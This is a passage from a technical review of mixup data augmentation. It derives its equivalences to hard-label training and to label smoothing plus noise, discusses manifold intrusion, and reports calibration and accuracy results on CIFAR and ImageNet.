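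Experiments also show that the choice of neighbourhood affects calibration. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) trained networks with many kinds of noise and tuned each method separately. On CIFAR-10, random crops and mirror images, which keep the hard label, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) to a half or a third of its original value. Mixup and label smoothing, which soften the label, increased it. But mixup had the best calibration of the methods tested on corrupted images, and it was among the most useful for reducing the ECE in text classification. All of these methods fit the VRM framework, so the framework alone does not predict which of them improves calibration.

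### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how far the risk on new data can exceed the risk measured in training. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*, proved one for VRM. Slightly simplified, it states that with high probability, for every function f the model could learn,

R(f) − R_vic(f) ≤ 4Ω + C/√n

C grows with the complexity of the set of functions. Ω compares the loss on real data with the loss on the neighbourhoods and is negative if the neighbourhoods are harder. The bound is then tighter than the corresponding one for ERM, and Zhang, Hsieh and Tao interpret this as better generalisation. That interpretation is too generous, because a smaller gap does not imply a smaller risk. Training on pure noise would also make the neighbourhoods harder than real data, and the gap would shrink only because R_vic had gone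 up.

The assumptions are also restrictive. The loss must be bounded, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. The analysis of Ω requires that smoothing over a neighbourhood bring any two functions closer together at each point. This condition fails when two networks agree exactly at a training point but disagree all around it, as flexible networks can.

Zhang, Hsieh and Tao give only an informal argument that mixup outperforms ERM because, with many examples and a suitable α, the mixup distribution approximates the true one. But averaging images of a cat and a lorry produces an overlay of the two that doesn't look like a real photograph, however large the training set is.

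A newer bound makes this problem measurable. Chapelle and colleagues allow any estimate of P, including one from a generative model. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) studies classifiers trained on real images plus images from such a model. Its bound tightens with more training data and loosens with a larger total variation distance between real and generated data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For any classifier, the risks under the two distributions differ by at most this distance times the largest possible loss.

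That inequality is almost uninformative for mixup. With ten equally common classes, nine in ten random pairs have different labels, and mixing them gives a soft label that never occurs in the real data. The distance is therefore at least 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Kua and Song note that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for deep networks, and they use theirs only to explain trends. In their experiments, generated images sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

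So if mixup works, it is not because it supplies more data like the real data. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, make the same argument about several popular augmentations. They study linear models, where augmentation adds a ridge penalty and changes the relative importance of directions in the data. In their analysis, the ridge penalty always helps, while the second effect can help or hurt. It hurts most in regression with more parameters than examples. In classification it often does no harm, because the error rate depends only on which class scores highest. Confidence also depends on the size of the scores, so a distortion that leaves accuracy unchanged could still worsen calibration.

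The ridge calculation suggests that it is more informative to rewrite the vicinal risk as the ordinary (ERM) loss plus a penalty and examine the penalty. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) does this for models that predict numbers. For mixup, the penalty involves the Jensen gap, the difference between the model's output at an average of inputs and the average of its outputs at those inputs. For classifiers, *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (2023) cites a 2020 result that expresses the mixup loss as the ERM loss plus penalties on the model's first and second derivatives with respect to the data.

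## Mixup: what it trains on and what it teaches

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues designed mixup to define a neighbourhood around training examples without human knowledge of the data, and to relate examples of different classes to each other.

### The algorithm

One training step works as follows:

1. Draw two training examples at random, (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j), with hard labels.
2. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
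3. Form the mixed input x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and the mixed label ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between ỹ and the network's prediction at x̃, and adjust the weights as in ordinary training.

In practice, mixup combines each batch of images with a shuffled copy of itself and uses one λ for the whole batch, so it adds almost no computing time. Mixing three or more examples at once brought no further gain. Averaging two documents makes no sense, so for text Thulasidasan and colleagues average the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the network.

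Suppose x_i shows a cat, x_j shows a lorry and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat photo and 100 in the lorry photo gets brightness 170. The target is 0.7 for "cat", 0.3 for "lorry" and 0 for "dog". If the network's logits for this image are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for lorry, its probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss is

−0.7 log 0.665 − 0.3 log 0.090 = 1.01

The derivatives of this loss are −0.035 for the cat logit, 0.245 for dog and −0.210 for lorry, so the step raises the lorry logit, lowers the dog logit and barely moves the cat logit. If the probability of "cat" were above 0.7, the step would lower the cat logit, whereas a step on the hard label "cat" never does. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the network predicts 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "lorry", which puts the cat logit log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, above the lorry logit. Unlike label smoothing,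 mixup leaves the target for "dog" at zero, so the gap between the cat and dog logits that minimises the loss is infinite.

The mixing strength α controls how evenly the two images mix. With α = 0.2, λ is usually close to 0 or 1, and in about two thirds of pairs the weaker image contributes less than 10%. With α = 1, every λ is equally likely. With α = 32, λ mostly lies between 0.38 and 0.62, so nearly every input is a nearly even blend of two images. As α approaches 0, λ is almost always 0 or 1, so each mixed example becomes one of the two originals and mixup becomes ERM.

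Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used α = 1 on the small CIFAR photographs. The test error of an 18-layer ResNet fell from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best, and larger ones caused underfitting, where the network fits even the training images poorly. The error of a ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs fell from 23.6% to 22.1%. Mixup generally helped more with larger networks and longer training. On one-second recordings of voice commands, α = 0.2 raised the error of a small network from 10.3% to 11.3% but lowered that of a larger one from 4.6% to 3.4%.

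Mixup also makes it harder for a network to memorise its training set. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A network trained with ERM learned the wrong labels with an error of only 0.64%, and its final test error was 44.6%. With mixup at α = 32, the network's predictions differed from the wrong labels in 85.7% of cases, and its final test error was 12.7%.

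### The best prediction at a point

Different pairs can produce the same mixed input x with different labels. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, only the average of those labels matters, and the loss-minimising prediction equals that average:

f*(x) = E[ỹ | x̃ = x]

The prediction that minimises mixup loss at a point x weights each label by how often mixup pairs it with x. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise by averaging over a small ball around x and letting the ball shrink. It proves that no continuous classifier has a lower mixup loss than the one defined by this limit.

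They also study a training set of three points on a line, which we can call a cat at 0, a lorry at 1 and another cat at 2. With α = 1, mixing the first cat with the lorry gives the label "half lorry" at x = 0.5, while mixing the two cats gives the label "cat" there. The two cats are twice as far apart as the first cat and the lorry, so their mixtures are spread half as densely and count half as much. The best probability of "lorry" at x = 0.5 is therefore (2/3) × 0.5 = 0.33, compared with 0.5 without the second cat. Right next to the lorry, it is (2/3) × 1 = 0.67.

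Exactly at the lorry, the best probability is 1, because the lorry is mixed with itself in one draw out of nine and any other pair lands on that point with probability zero. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the same holds for every finite training set, as long as λ has a continuous distribution. The best prediction can therefore jump at a training point, which a neural network can't do because it is a continuous function. When they trained a small network on the three points with α = 1, its probability for the middle point's class was 0.84, between 0.67 and 1. With α = 32 it was 0.40, so the network misclassified one of its three training examples.

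That failure depends on the training points lying on a line. If no training example lies on a line between two others that include at least one from a different class, the best prediction gives the correct class probability 1 at every training example and is continuous there. Photographs seem to come close to meeting this condition. Chidambaram and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of handwritten digits with α = 1,024, which makes almost every input an even blend. Its accuracy on the original training images stayed within one percentage point of that of a network trained with ERM, although it had hardly ever seen those images unmixed.

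The formula also allows soft predictions at points where every mixed label is hard. Suppose there are two cats at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and two lorries at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both pairs have their midpoint at the origin. Mixing the cats gives the label "cat" and mixing the lorries gives "lorry", so the best prediction at the origin is 0.5 for each class.

Because most mixed labels are soft, the mixup loss can't approach zero as the ordinary loss can. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that with α = 1 and C equally common classes, the loss is never below (C − 1)/(2C), which is 0.45 for ten classes. This bound is the probability that a random pair has different labels, (C − 1)/C, multiplied by the entropy of the label (λ, 1 − λ) averaged over all λ, which is 1/2. A network reaches the bound only if it predicts every mixed label exactly, which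 requires a finite gap between the cat and lorry logits at every point on the line between a cat image and a lorry image, except the two ends.

### The same loss with hard labels

In the blog post *mixup: Data-Dependent Data Augmentation*, Ferenc Huszár (2017) pointed out that mixup doesn't need soft labels. For cross-entropy, it has the same expected loss as a method that mixes the inputs but keeps the first example's hard label, and draws λ from Beta(α + 1, α) instead of Beta(α, α).

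First, cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss for the mixed label splits into two parts. If ℓ(x̃, y) is the loss at x̃ for the label y, then

ℓ(x̃, λy_1 + (1 − λ)y_2) = λ ℓ(x̃, y_1) + (1 − λ) ℓ(x̃, y_2)

Second, the right-hand side is the expected loss when a coin toss B chooses the hard label. The label is y_1 if B = 1, which happens with probability λ, and y_2 if B = 0.

Third, reverse the order of the draws, so that the coin comes first and λ second. Since λ is symmetric around 1/2, the coin comes up 1 half the time. By Bayes' rule, the density of λ given B = 1 is proportional to the density of λ times the probability of B = 1:

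λ^(α−1) (1 − λ)^(α−1) × λ = λ^α (1 − λ)^(α−1)

This is a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. Given B = 0, the same calculation gives Beta(α, α + 1). *MixACM* (2021) writes out this step for the general case, where the original distribution may be asymmetric.

Fourth, look at the two cases together. If B = 1, the label belongs to example 1, whose share λ has a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. If B = 0, the label belongs to example 2, whose share 1 − λ also has a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. Both examples come from the same training set, so the two cases differ only in the names of the examples. Therefore

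E[ℓ(λx_1 + (1 − λ)x_2, λy_1 + (1 − λ)y_2)], with λ from Beta(α, α)

= E[ℓ(λx_1 + (1 − λ)x_2, y_1)], with λ from Beta(α + 1, α)

The formulas in Huszár's post reverse the two parameters, but his code has them in the right order. In the hard-label version, the example that supplies the label makes up an average of (α + 1)/(2α + 1) of the mixed input, which is 0.86 for α = 0.2 and 0.67 for α = 1.

The best predictions must be the same in both versions, and the cat and the lorry show how. Consider the blend that is 70% cat. In the hard-label version it sometimes has the label "cat", when the program draws the cat first and λ = 0.7, and sometimes "lorry", when it draws the lorry first and λ = 0.3. The ratio of the two densities is

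(0.7^α × 0.3^(α−1)) / (0.3^α × 0.7^(α−1)) = 0.7/0.3

So 70% of the labels at that point are "cat", whatever α is. Soft predictions are best there because the neighbourhoods of the cat and the lorry overlap and their labels disagree. Mixup's neighbourhoods overlap in any number of dimensions because both include the line between the cat and the lorry, whereas Gaussian neighbourhoods barely overlap for images. Huszár makes the same observation and adds that this makes the best prediction more or less unique, so training should reach it, or something close to it, quite consistently.

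The hard-label form doesn't use the second image's label, so that image could be unlabelled. This form also makes mixup a kind of input noise with an unchanged label, which simplifies the mathematics. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, use it to approximate the mixup loss by the ERM loss plus penalties on the network's derivatives. The average share of the other example, α/(2α + 1), sets the strength of the first penalty, and the average squared share sets the strength of the others. In tests on a small two-dimensional dataset, the approximation stayed close to the real mixup loss throughout training.

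The identity concerns the expected loss, and individual steps are noisier with hard labels, just as random labels were noisier than smoothed ones for Pereyra and colleagues. *Data Interpolating Prediction* (Shimada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) compared the two versions with α = 1. At test time, both mixed each image with random training images and averaged 500 predictions. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet had an error of 4.36% with mixed labels, 4.83% with hard labels and 5.68% without any mixing. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 21.97%, 23.33% and 25.25%. Mixed labels also did better with a VGG-16 on both datasets. The extra noise with hard labels is the likely reason, since the expected loss is identical.

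### When a mixed image collides with a real one

Averaging labels can also produce contradictions. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) gives the example of averaging a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5, which produces an image that looks much like an 8. Mixup labels this image half "1" and half "5", although the training set contains real 8s that look almost the same. The paper calls this manifold intrusion, which happens when a mixed input falls inside the data manifold, the set of all valid inputs, such as all images that show a digit.

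Guo, Mao and Zhang prove that intrusion always creates a conflict. They assume that every input on the manifold has exactly one correct class, so a perfect classifier gives it a hard label. Mixup instead gives the input a label spread over the two classes of the original pair. No function can give both answers at the same input, so the network can't fit both the real example and the mixed one. Under the averaging formula, the best prediction is the weighted average of the labels. If a tenth of the training weight at some image came from a real 8 and the rest from blends of 1 and 5, the best probability of "8" would be 0.1.

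Intrusion is easy to produce in two dimensions. Shimada and colleagues trained networks on points arranged in spirals, where a straight line between two points of one class can cross the other class, and found that mixup reduced accuracy. The lorry between two cats on a line is the simplest case, because blends of the two cats can land on the lorry.

How often intrusion happens with photographs is less clear. Guo, Mao and Zhang trained on 20% of CIFAR-100 and found that some values of α made the network worse than training without mixup, which they attribute to intrusion. But intrusion should cause errors on the training images, and Chidambaram and colleagues found almost no such errors with α = 1,024 on the full dataset. An unsuitable α could also hurt in other ways, for example by leaving too few nearly unmixed images. Thulasidasan and colleagues likewise link the underconfidence of networks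 trained with a large α to intrusion, although a larger α also makes the labels softer, which lowers confidence even without intrusion.

Liu and colleagues treat intrusion as the worst case of a more general problem. They assume that every input, including a blend, has true class probabilities, and they call the mixed label noisy if its most likely class differs from the true one. When the blend's true class is neither of the originals' classes, as with the 8, the label is certainly wrong. When it is one of the two, the label is wrong for some values of λ. If both originals and the blend belong to the same class, the label is right.

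The two accounts disagree about whether an ordinary blend, such as an overlay of a cat and a lorry, has a correct label. Guo, Mao and Zhang hold that it lies off the manifold and has none, so no label for it can be wrong. Liu and colleagues hold that it does have one, which mixup may get wrong. Few people would insist on a single correct class for such an overlay, so the noise rate in Liu and colleagues' account is hard to measure on photographs.

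Experiments by Liu and colleagues fit the idea. Neural networks tend to learn the clean pattern in noisy data first and the noise later, so mixup's benefit should fade with very long training. Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without other augmentation. Test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs with mixup, but did not fall with ERM. When they added random crops and mirror images, the fall came much later. Their mathematical explanation covers a regression model with fixed features, and they concede that it may not fully explain classification.

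Several remedies restrict which pairs are mixed or with what weights. Guo, Mao and Zhang train an extra network to learn mixing weights that avoid collisions, and their method outperformed ordinary mixup on several image datasets. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes a local form of mixup. Huszár also considered mixing only near neighbours but soon doubted the idea, because distances in pixel space mean little for real images. An early result from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues supports his doubts. Mixing each CIFAR-10 image only with one of its 200 nearest neighbours gave an error of 4.98%, compared with 4.24% for random pairs.

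### Separating the inputs from the labels

Mixup changes inputs and labels together, so its benefits could come from either change or from the link between them. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested the parts separately with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, running every variant with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When only the inputs are mixed, the mixed image keeps the hard label of whichever original has the larger share. Where the table gives a range, they tried several settings.

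| Training method | Test error (%), weight decay 0.0001 | Test error (%), weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Gaussian noise on inputs | 5.53 to 7.16 | 5.04 to 7.24 |
| Label smoothing | 5.25 to 5.34 | 5.02 to 5.17 |
| Inputs mixed, label of the nearer image | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Inputs mixed, label smoothing | 4.98 to 5.25 | 5.06 to 5.40 |
| Mixup | 4.24 | 4.68 |

With the smaller weight decay, mixing only the inputs lowers the error by 0.36 percentage points, label smoothing by up to 0.28, and the two together by up to 0.55. Mixup lowers it by 1.29. The combination in the fifth row also has mixed inputs and soft labels, but its labels don't depend on λ, so an image that is 51% cat gets the same label as one that is 99% cat. Matching the label's proportions to the input's therefore seems to matter a great deal for accuracy.

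The first column somewhat overstates mixup's advantage, because the smaller weight decay suits mixup and the larger one suits ERM. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues ran both for this reason. With each method at its better setting, ERM has an error of 5.18% and mixup 4.24%, a gain of 0.94 points. The best combination of mixed inputs and label smoothing has an error of 4.98%, so the ranking doesn't change. The experiment covers one network on one dataset and measures only accuracy.

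Thulasidasan and colleagues ran a similar test for calibration on several image datasets and networks. They mixed the images as usual but gave each mixed image the hard label of the original that contributed more to it. This version did not keep mixup's improvement in calibration, which suggests that the improvement does not come from more varied images alone. They concluded that hard labels contribute to overconfidence.

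This is consistent with Huszár's identity, in which hard labels give exactly the same expected loss as mixup, because the two schemes choose the hard label differently. With the nearer-image rule, a blend that is 70% cat always gets the label "cat". In Huszár's scheme, it gets "cat" 70% of the time and "lorry" 30% of the time. Over all pairs, his scheme uses the label of the farther image a quarter of the time with α = 1 and about a tenth of the time with α = 0.2.

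With the cat at x = −1 and the lorry at x = 1 again, the averaging formula gives the best probability of "lorry" between them. Under mixup, with soft labels or with Huszár's hard ones, it is (1 + x)/2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The nearer-image rule also adds many new images, but it teaches the network to be certain about nearly all of them. Under that rule, the best probability is 0 left of the midpoint and 1 right of it. Because all labels on each side agree, training keeps pushing the logits apart there, and the ideal confidence for a blend that is 51% cat is 1.

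The experiment therefore shows that mixing inputs is not enough to improve calibration, but it does not show that the labels have to be soft. The expected loss depends on the average label at each point, and a hard label drawn with the right probabilities has the same average as a soft one. Huszár's scheme should then have the same effect on calibration as mixup, apart from the extra noise in training. The comparison by Shimada and colleagues covers error rates, so it doesn't test this. Mixup can also be compared directly with label smoothing through the average label, because *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) rewrites mixup as training on modified examples plus random noise, and the modified labels correspond to label smoothing with a particular ε.

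## Mixup rewritten as label smoothing plus noise

Carratino, Cissé, Jenatton and Vert prove in *On Mixup Regularization* that mixup is exactly equivalent to ordinary training on modified examples with added noise. The modification moves every input towards the average input and applies label smoothing by moving every label towards the average label. Huszár's hard-label identity is also exact but leaves the labels unchanged, so the theorem alone does not show how much of mixup's effect on confidence comes from smoothed labels.

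### Deriving the decomposition

The mixup loss is an average over all ordered pairs of training examples (i, j) and all mixing weights λ:

L_mix = E_{i,j,λ}[ ℓ(λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j) ]

A blend that is 30% cat and 70% lorry appears in this average twice, once as (cat, lorry) with λ = 0.3 and once as (lorry, cat) with λ = 0.7. Both versions have the same density because the Beta(α, α) distribution is symmetric. The average therefore stays the same if we keep only the version in which the first example has the larger share and count it double. The first example's weight then follows the Beta distribution restricted to values between 1/2 and 1. We write θ for this weight and call its average, θ̄, the shrinkage factor.

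Now fix the first example i and average the mixed input and label over θ and the random partner j. On average, the partner contributes the mean training input x̄ and the mean label ȳ, so the results are

x′_i = θ̄x_i + (1 − θ̄)x̄

y′_i = θ̄y_i + (1 − θ̄)ȳ

Each actual blend differs from these averages by some amount. If δ_i is the difference in the input and η_i the difference in the label, both average to zero by construction, and the loss becomes

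L_mix = (1/n) Σ_i E_{θ,j}[ ℓ(x′_i + δ_i, y′_i + η_i) ]

With α = 1, θ is equally likely to take any value between 1/2 and 1, so θ̄ = 0.75. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the training-set average at its position is 120, its new brightness is 180. The average of many photographs is close to a grey blur, so the shrunken image looks paler than the original.

In the one-dimensional example, with a cat at x = −1 and a lorry at x = 1, the average input is 0. The shrunken lorry is at 0.75, and its label is 0.875 "lorry". Half the time the partner is also the lorry, and the blend lands on the lorry, 0.25 to the right of the shrunken point and with a label 0.125 higher. The rest of the time the partner is the cat, and the blend lands anywhere between 0 and 1. The label noise is half the input noise, because a blend at x has the label (1 + x)/2. Smoothing the labels and adding separate noise to the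 inputs would not produce this link.

The noise is fairly large. Carratino and colleagues show that the covariance of δ_i is

σ²(x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ + γ²Σ

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, σ² is the variance of θ and γ² is the average of (1 − θ)². The first part comes from the varying share of image i and the second from the partner image. With α = 1, σ² is 1/48 and γ² is 1/12. Averaged over the training set, the noise then has about 10% of the variance of the original inputs, while the shrunken inputs have 56%.

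### The amount of smoothing

The shrunken label is (1 − ε)y_i + εȳ, where ε = 1 − θ̄. This is the label smoothing formula with the average label ȳ as the fixed distribution. If the classes are equally common, ȳ is the uniform distribution.

To compute θ̄, one averages λ over the upper half of the Beta(α, α) distribution. Multiplying that density by λ gives half the density of Beta(α + 1, α), the same step as in Huszár's identity. So θ̄ is the probability that a Beta(α + 1, α) variable exceeds 1/2:

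θ̄ = 1 − I(1/2; α + 1, α)

I(x; a, b) is the regularised incomplete beta function, the probability that a Beta(a, b) variable is less than x. The smoothing ε is therefore I(1/2; α + 1, α). This is also the probability that Huszár's scheme uses the label of the farther image, and it equals a quarter when α = 1. The table shows the result for ten equally common classes.

| Mixing strength α | ε | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
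|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.856 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.836 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.595 | 0.045 |

With α = 0.2, a common choice for ImageNet, mixup smooths labels about as much as label smoothing with the usual ε = 0.1. With α = 1, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, it smooths them two and a half times as much.

If some classes are more common than others, mixup softens the labels of rare classes more. Suppose 90% of the training images show cats, 10% show lorries, and α = 1. The average cat label becomes 0.975 "cat", but the average lorry label becomes 0.775 "lorry", because lorry images are usually mixed with cat images. Uniform label smoothing with the same ε would give both classes 0.875.

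Valdenegro-Toro describes mixup as instance-dependent label smoothing. In this decomposition, the fraction ε is the same for every example, and the variation between examples is in the noise. Medina and colleagues cite the analysis to show how mixup constrains a model between training samples. Both descriptions fit the theorem, since the smoothed label goes with the paler image and the noise spreads that image along the lines to its partners.

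### The entropy bound

Carratino and colleagues prove that this kind of label smoothing makes a linear classifier less certain. They compare two linear models trained with cross-entropy on the same original inputs, one with hard labels and one with the smoothed labels y′_i. If H_hard and H_smooth are the models' average predictive entropies over the training examples, then

H_smooth ≥ θ̄ · H_hard + (1 − θ̄) · H(ȳ)

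With ten equally common classes, H(ȳ) is log 10, or 2.30. Even if the hard-label model's predictions all had zero entropy, the smoothed model's average entropy would be at least 0.58 with α = 1 and 0.23 with α = 0.2.

The proof uses the fact that when a linear model is fitted with cross-entropy, its errors (prediction minus label), multiplied by any input feature and summed over the training set, total zero. Among all sets of predictions with this property, the fitted model's have the highest average entropy. Moving each of the hard-label model's predictions a fraction ε of the way towards ȳ gives predictions that have this property for the smoothed labels, so the smoothed model's average entropy must be at least as high as theirs. Because entropy is concave, each of these predictions has at least the weighted average of the entropies of the original prediction and ȳ, which gives the bound.

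The result covers only linear models and their training examples. It leaves out the shrunken inputs and the noise, so it is more a theorem about label smoothing than about mixup. The proof does not carry over to deep networks, because they learn their own features and the labels affect those features. Higher entropy also does not imply better calibration. As supporting evidence, Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its test predictions were very confident with ERM, less so with label smoothing, and less still with mixup. How the last two compare depends on the ε chosen for label smoothing.

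### What the noise does

Carratino and colleagues study the noise by approximating the loss near each shrunken example with a quadratic function, a second-order Taylor expansion. Because the noise averages to zero, the linear terms drop out, and what remains depends on the noise's variance. Gaussian noise on the inputs of a linear regression led to the ridge penalty in the same way. Mixup produces more terms because the labels are noisy too, and their noise is correlated with the input noise.

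For two classes, let f be the logit gap in favour of the second class and p_i the predicted probability of that class at x′_i. The main penalty is

(1/2n) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) ‖∇f(x′_i) − J_i‖²

The gradient ∇f is the model's slope, or how fast the logit gap changes with the input. The norm gives more weight to directions with larger noise. J_i is a target slope. It equals the slope of a straight-line fit of the labels to the inputs, with extra weight on example i, divided by p_i(1 − p_i).

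Dropout penalises the slope itself and so pulls it towards zero, whereas mixup pulls it towards J_i. In the cat and lorry example with α = 1, the straight line through the labels rises by 0.5 per unit of x. If the prediction at the shrunken lorry matches its label of 0.875, the target slope is 0.5/(0.875 × 0.125), or 4.57. This equals the slope of the best logit gap, log((1 + x)/(1 − x)), at x = 0.75, so the penalty on this ideal classifier is zero.

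As in Wager and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise, the factor p_i(1 − p_i) shrinks the penalty as predictions become confident. With hard labels, training would push p_i towards 1 and the penalty would largely disappear. The smoothed labels keep p_i near 0.875, where the factor is still 0.11. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this interaction may explain why mixing only the inputs works less well than mixing both inputs and labels.

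For the two-class loss, the expansion has two more terms. One involves the curvature of f, and the other partly cancels the penalty above. Multiplying out the square and adding up the slope terms gives a penalty on steep slopes, which fades as predictions become more confident, minus a reward for slopes that follow the labels, which does not fade. When predictions are very confident, the noise terms therefore push the model towards even steeper slopes, and only the loss on the smoothed labels limits the steepness.

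Carratino and colleagues tested the approximation by training LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, leaving out the curvature term because it made training unstable. The training and test curves were close to those of real mixup. They also compared networks trained in three ways. The mixup network had the smallest penalty terms but not the smallest loss on the modified data, as expected if mixup accepts a higher loss in exchange for smaller penalties.

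### An expansion without label smoothing

Zhang, Deng and colleagues, whose expansion starts from the hard-label identity, keep the label hard and expand around the original input x_i instead of the shrunken one. Since partners pull the input towards the centre of the data on average, the linear term does not vanish. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, it is

(s/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i) ∇f(x_i)·(x̄ − x_i)

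where s = α/(2α + 1) is the average share of the partner. The remaining terms penalise the slope, again with the factor p_i(1 − p_i), and the curvature. They describe their version as much simpler than that of Carratino and colleagues, and they use it to show that mixup approximately minimises an upper bound on the loss under small adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input designed to cause mistakes.

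However, the simpler version predicts confidence poorly. The table compares the exact mixup loss with the two approximations for a linear model with logit gap wx on the cat and lorry example, with α = 1.

| Loss | Value at w = 2 | Value at w = 4 | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixup loss | 0.32 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Expansion around shrunken inputs and smoothed labels | 0.32 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Expansion around original inputs and hard labels | 0.28 | 0.09 | none (falls towards 0) |

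The exact loss and the expansion of Carratino and colleagues both stop the logits from growing. In the expansion around the original inputs, every term fades once the model is confident, so the expansion keeps falling as w grows and predicts no limit on confidence. The close agreement that Zhang, Deng and colleagues found in their tests is compatible with this result if the weights stayed moderate.

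They also give a shorter formula for linear models, in which the penalty is proportional to the average of (1 − λ)²/λ², with λ drawn from Beta(α + 1, α). That average is infinite for α ≤ 1, which includes all the usual settings for images.

Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*, extended the expansion around the original inputs to all orders and showed that mixup regularises derivatives of every order. They also found that the linear term can have the wrong sign and favour a steeper slope, depending on how the network's error and slope align. They saw this early in training for two ResNets on CIFAR-10. To correct it, they added the absolute value of an approximation of this term to the mixup loss, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 percentage points over mixup.

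### A correction at test time

If mixup trains a network on shrunken inputs and shrunken labels, then an ordinary test image is slightly out of place. Carratino and colleagues therefore propose to shrink each test image in the same way and then undo the shrinkage in the output:

corrected output = f(θ̄x + (1 − θ̄)x̄)/θ̄ + ȳ(1 − 1/θ̄)

Here f gives the logits. With equally common classes, the last term adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. The output step is then equivalent to dividing the logits by θ̄, which is temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. This raises confidence by multiplying the logits by 1.11 for α = 0.2, 1.22 for α = 0.5 and 1.33 for α = 1. The value of α fixes the temperature in advance, without held-out data.

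The correction also changes the input, so it is not exactly a preset temperature. Suppose the training inputs average to zero and the network is homogeneous, so that multiplying an input by 0.75 multiplies every logit by 0.75. Then shrinking the input cancels the division by θ̄, and the correction has no effect if the classes are equally common. Real networks usually contain additive constants that break this rule, so the size of the effect depends on the network.

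The output step also only partly undoes the smoothing, because mixup shrinks the labels, which are probabilities, while the correction rescales logits. With ten classes and α = 1, a network that had learned the smoothed targets would give the correct class a probability of 0.775. Dividing its logits by 0.75 raises this to 0.915, still below the original label of 1.

Carratino and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with mixup and tested it with and without the correction. They used the ordinary test images and three other sets: ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes; ImageNet-C, with corruptions such as blur and noise; and ImageNet-A, natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

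| Test images | α = 0.25, uncorrected | α = 0.25, corrected | α = 0.5, uncorrected | α = 0.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.072 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.363 | 0.432 | 0.316 | 0.432 |

With α = 0.5, the correction cut the ECE on ordinary images from 0.071 to 0.028 and raised accuracy slightly, from 77.7% to 77.8%. On the corrupted images it raised the ECE from 0.079 to 0.110 and lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 47.2%. Because the correction mainly raises confidence, a drop in ECE suggests the network was underconfident before it, and a rise suggests the network is overconfident after it. Without the correction, the network trained with α = 0.5 was underconfident on ordinary images, but its lower confidence suited the corrupted images, where accuracy was much lower.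 With α = 0.25, the network was already well calibrated on ordinary images, and the correction made calibration worse on all four sets.

The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar. On ordinary test images, the correction generally improved accuracy, loss and ECE. On corrupted versions of these datasets, with 19 types of corruption at five strengths, uncorrected mixup did better overall, and its advantage grew with the strength of the corruption.

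*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a related trade-off, in which mixup settings that make a network robust to corruption can make its calibration much worse. It proposes an extra penalty on the network's gradients, which reduced the ECE substantially and kept most of the robustness.

Carratino and colleagues also applied the correction to networks trained with ERM, and it always made the networks perform worse. They take this as a sign that the correction is specific to mixup. The ECE results are weak evidence for this, because ERM networks are usually overconfident and almost any method that raises their confidence would increase their ECE.

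### How much credit label smoothing deserves

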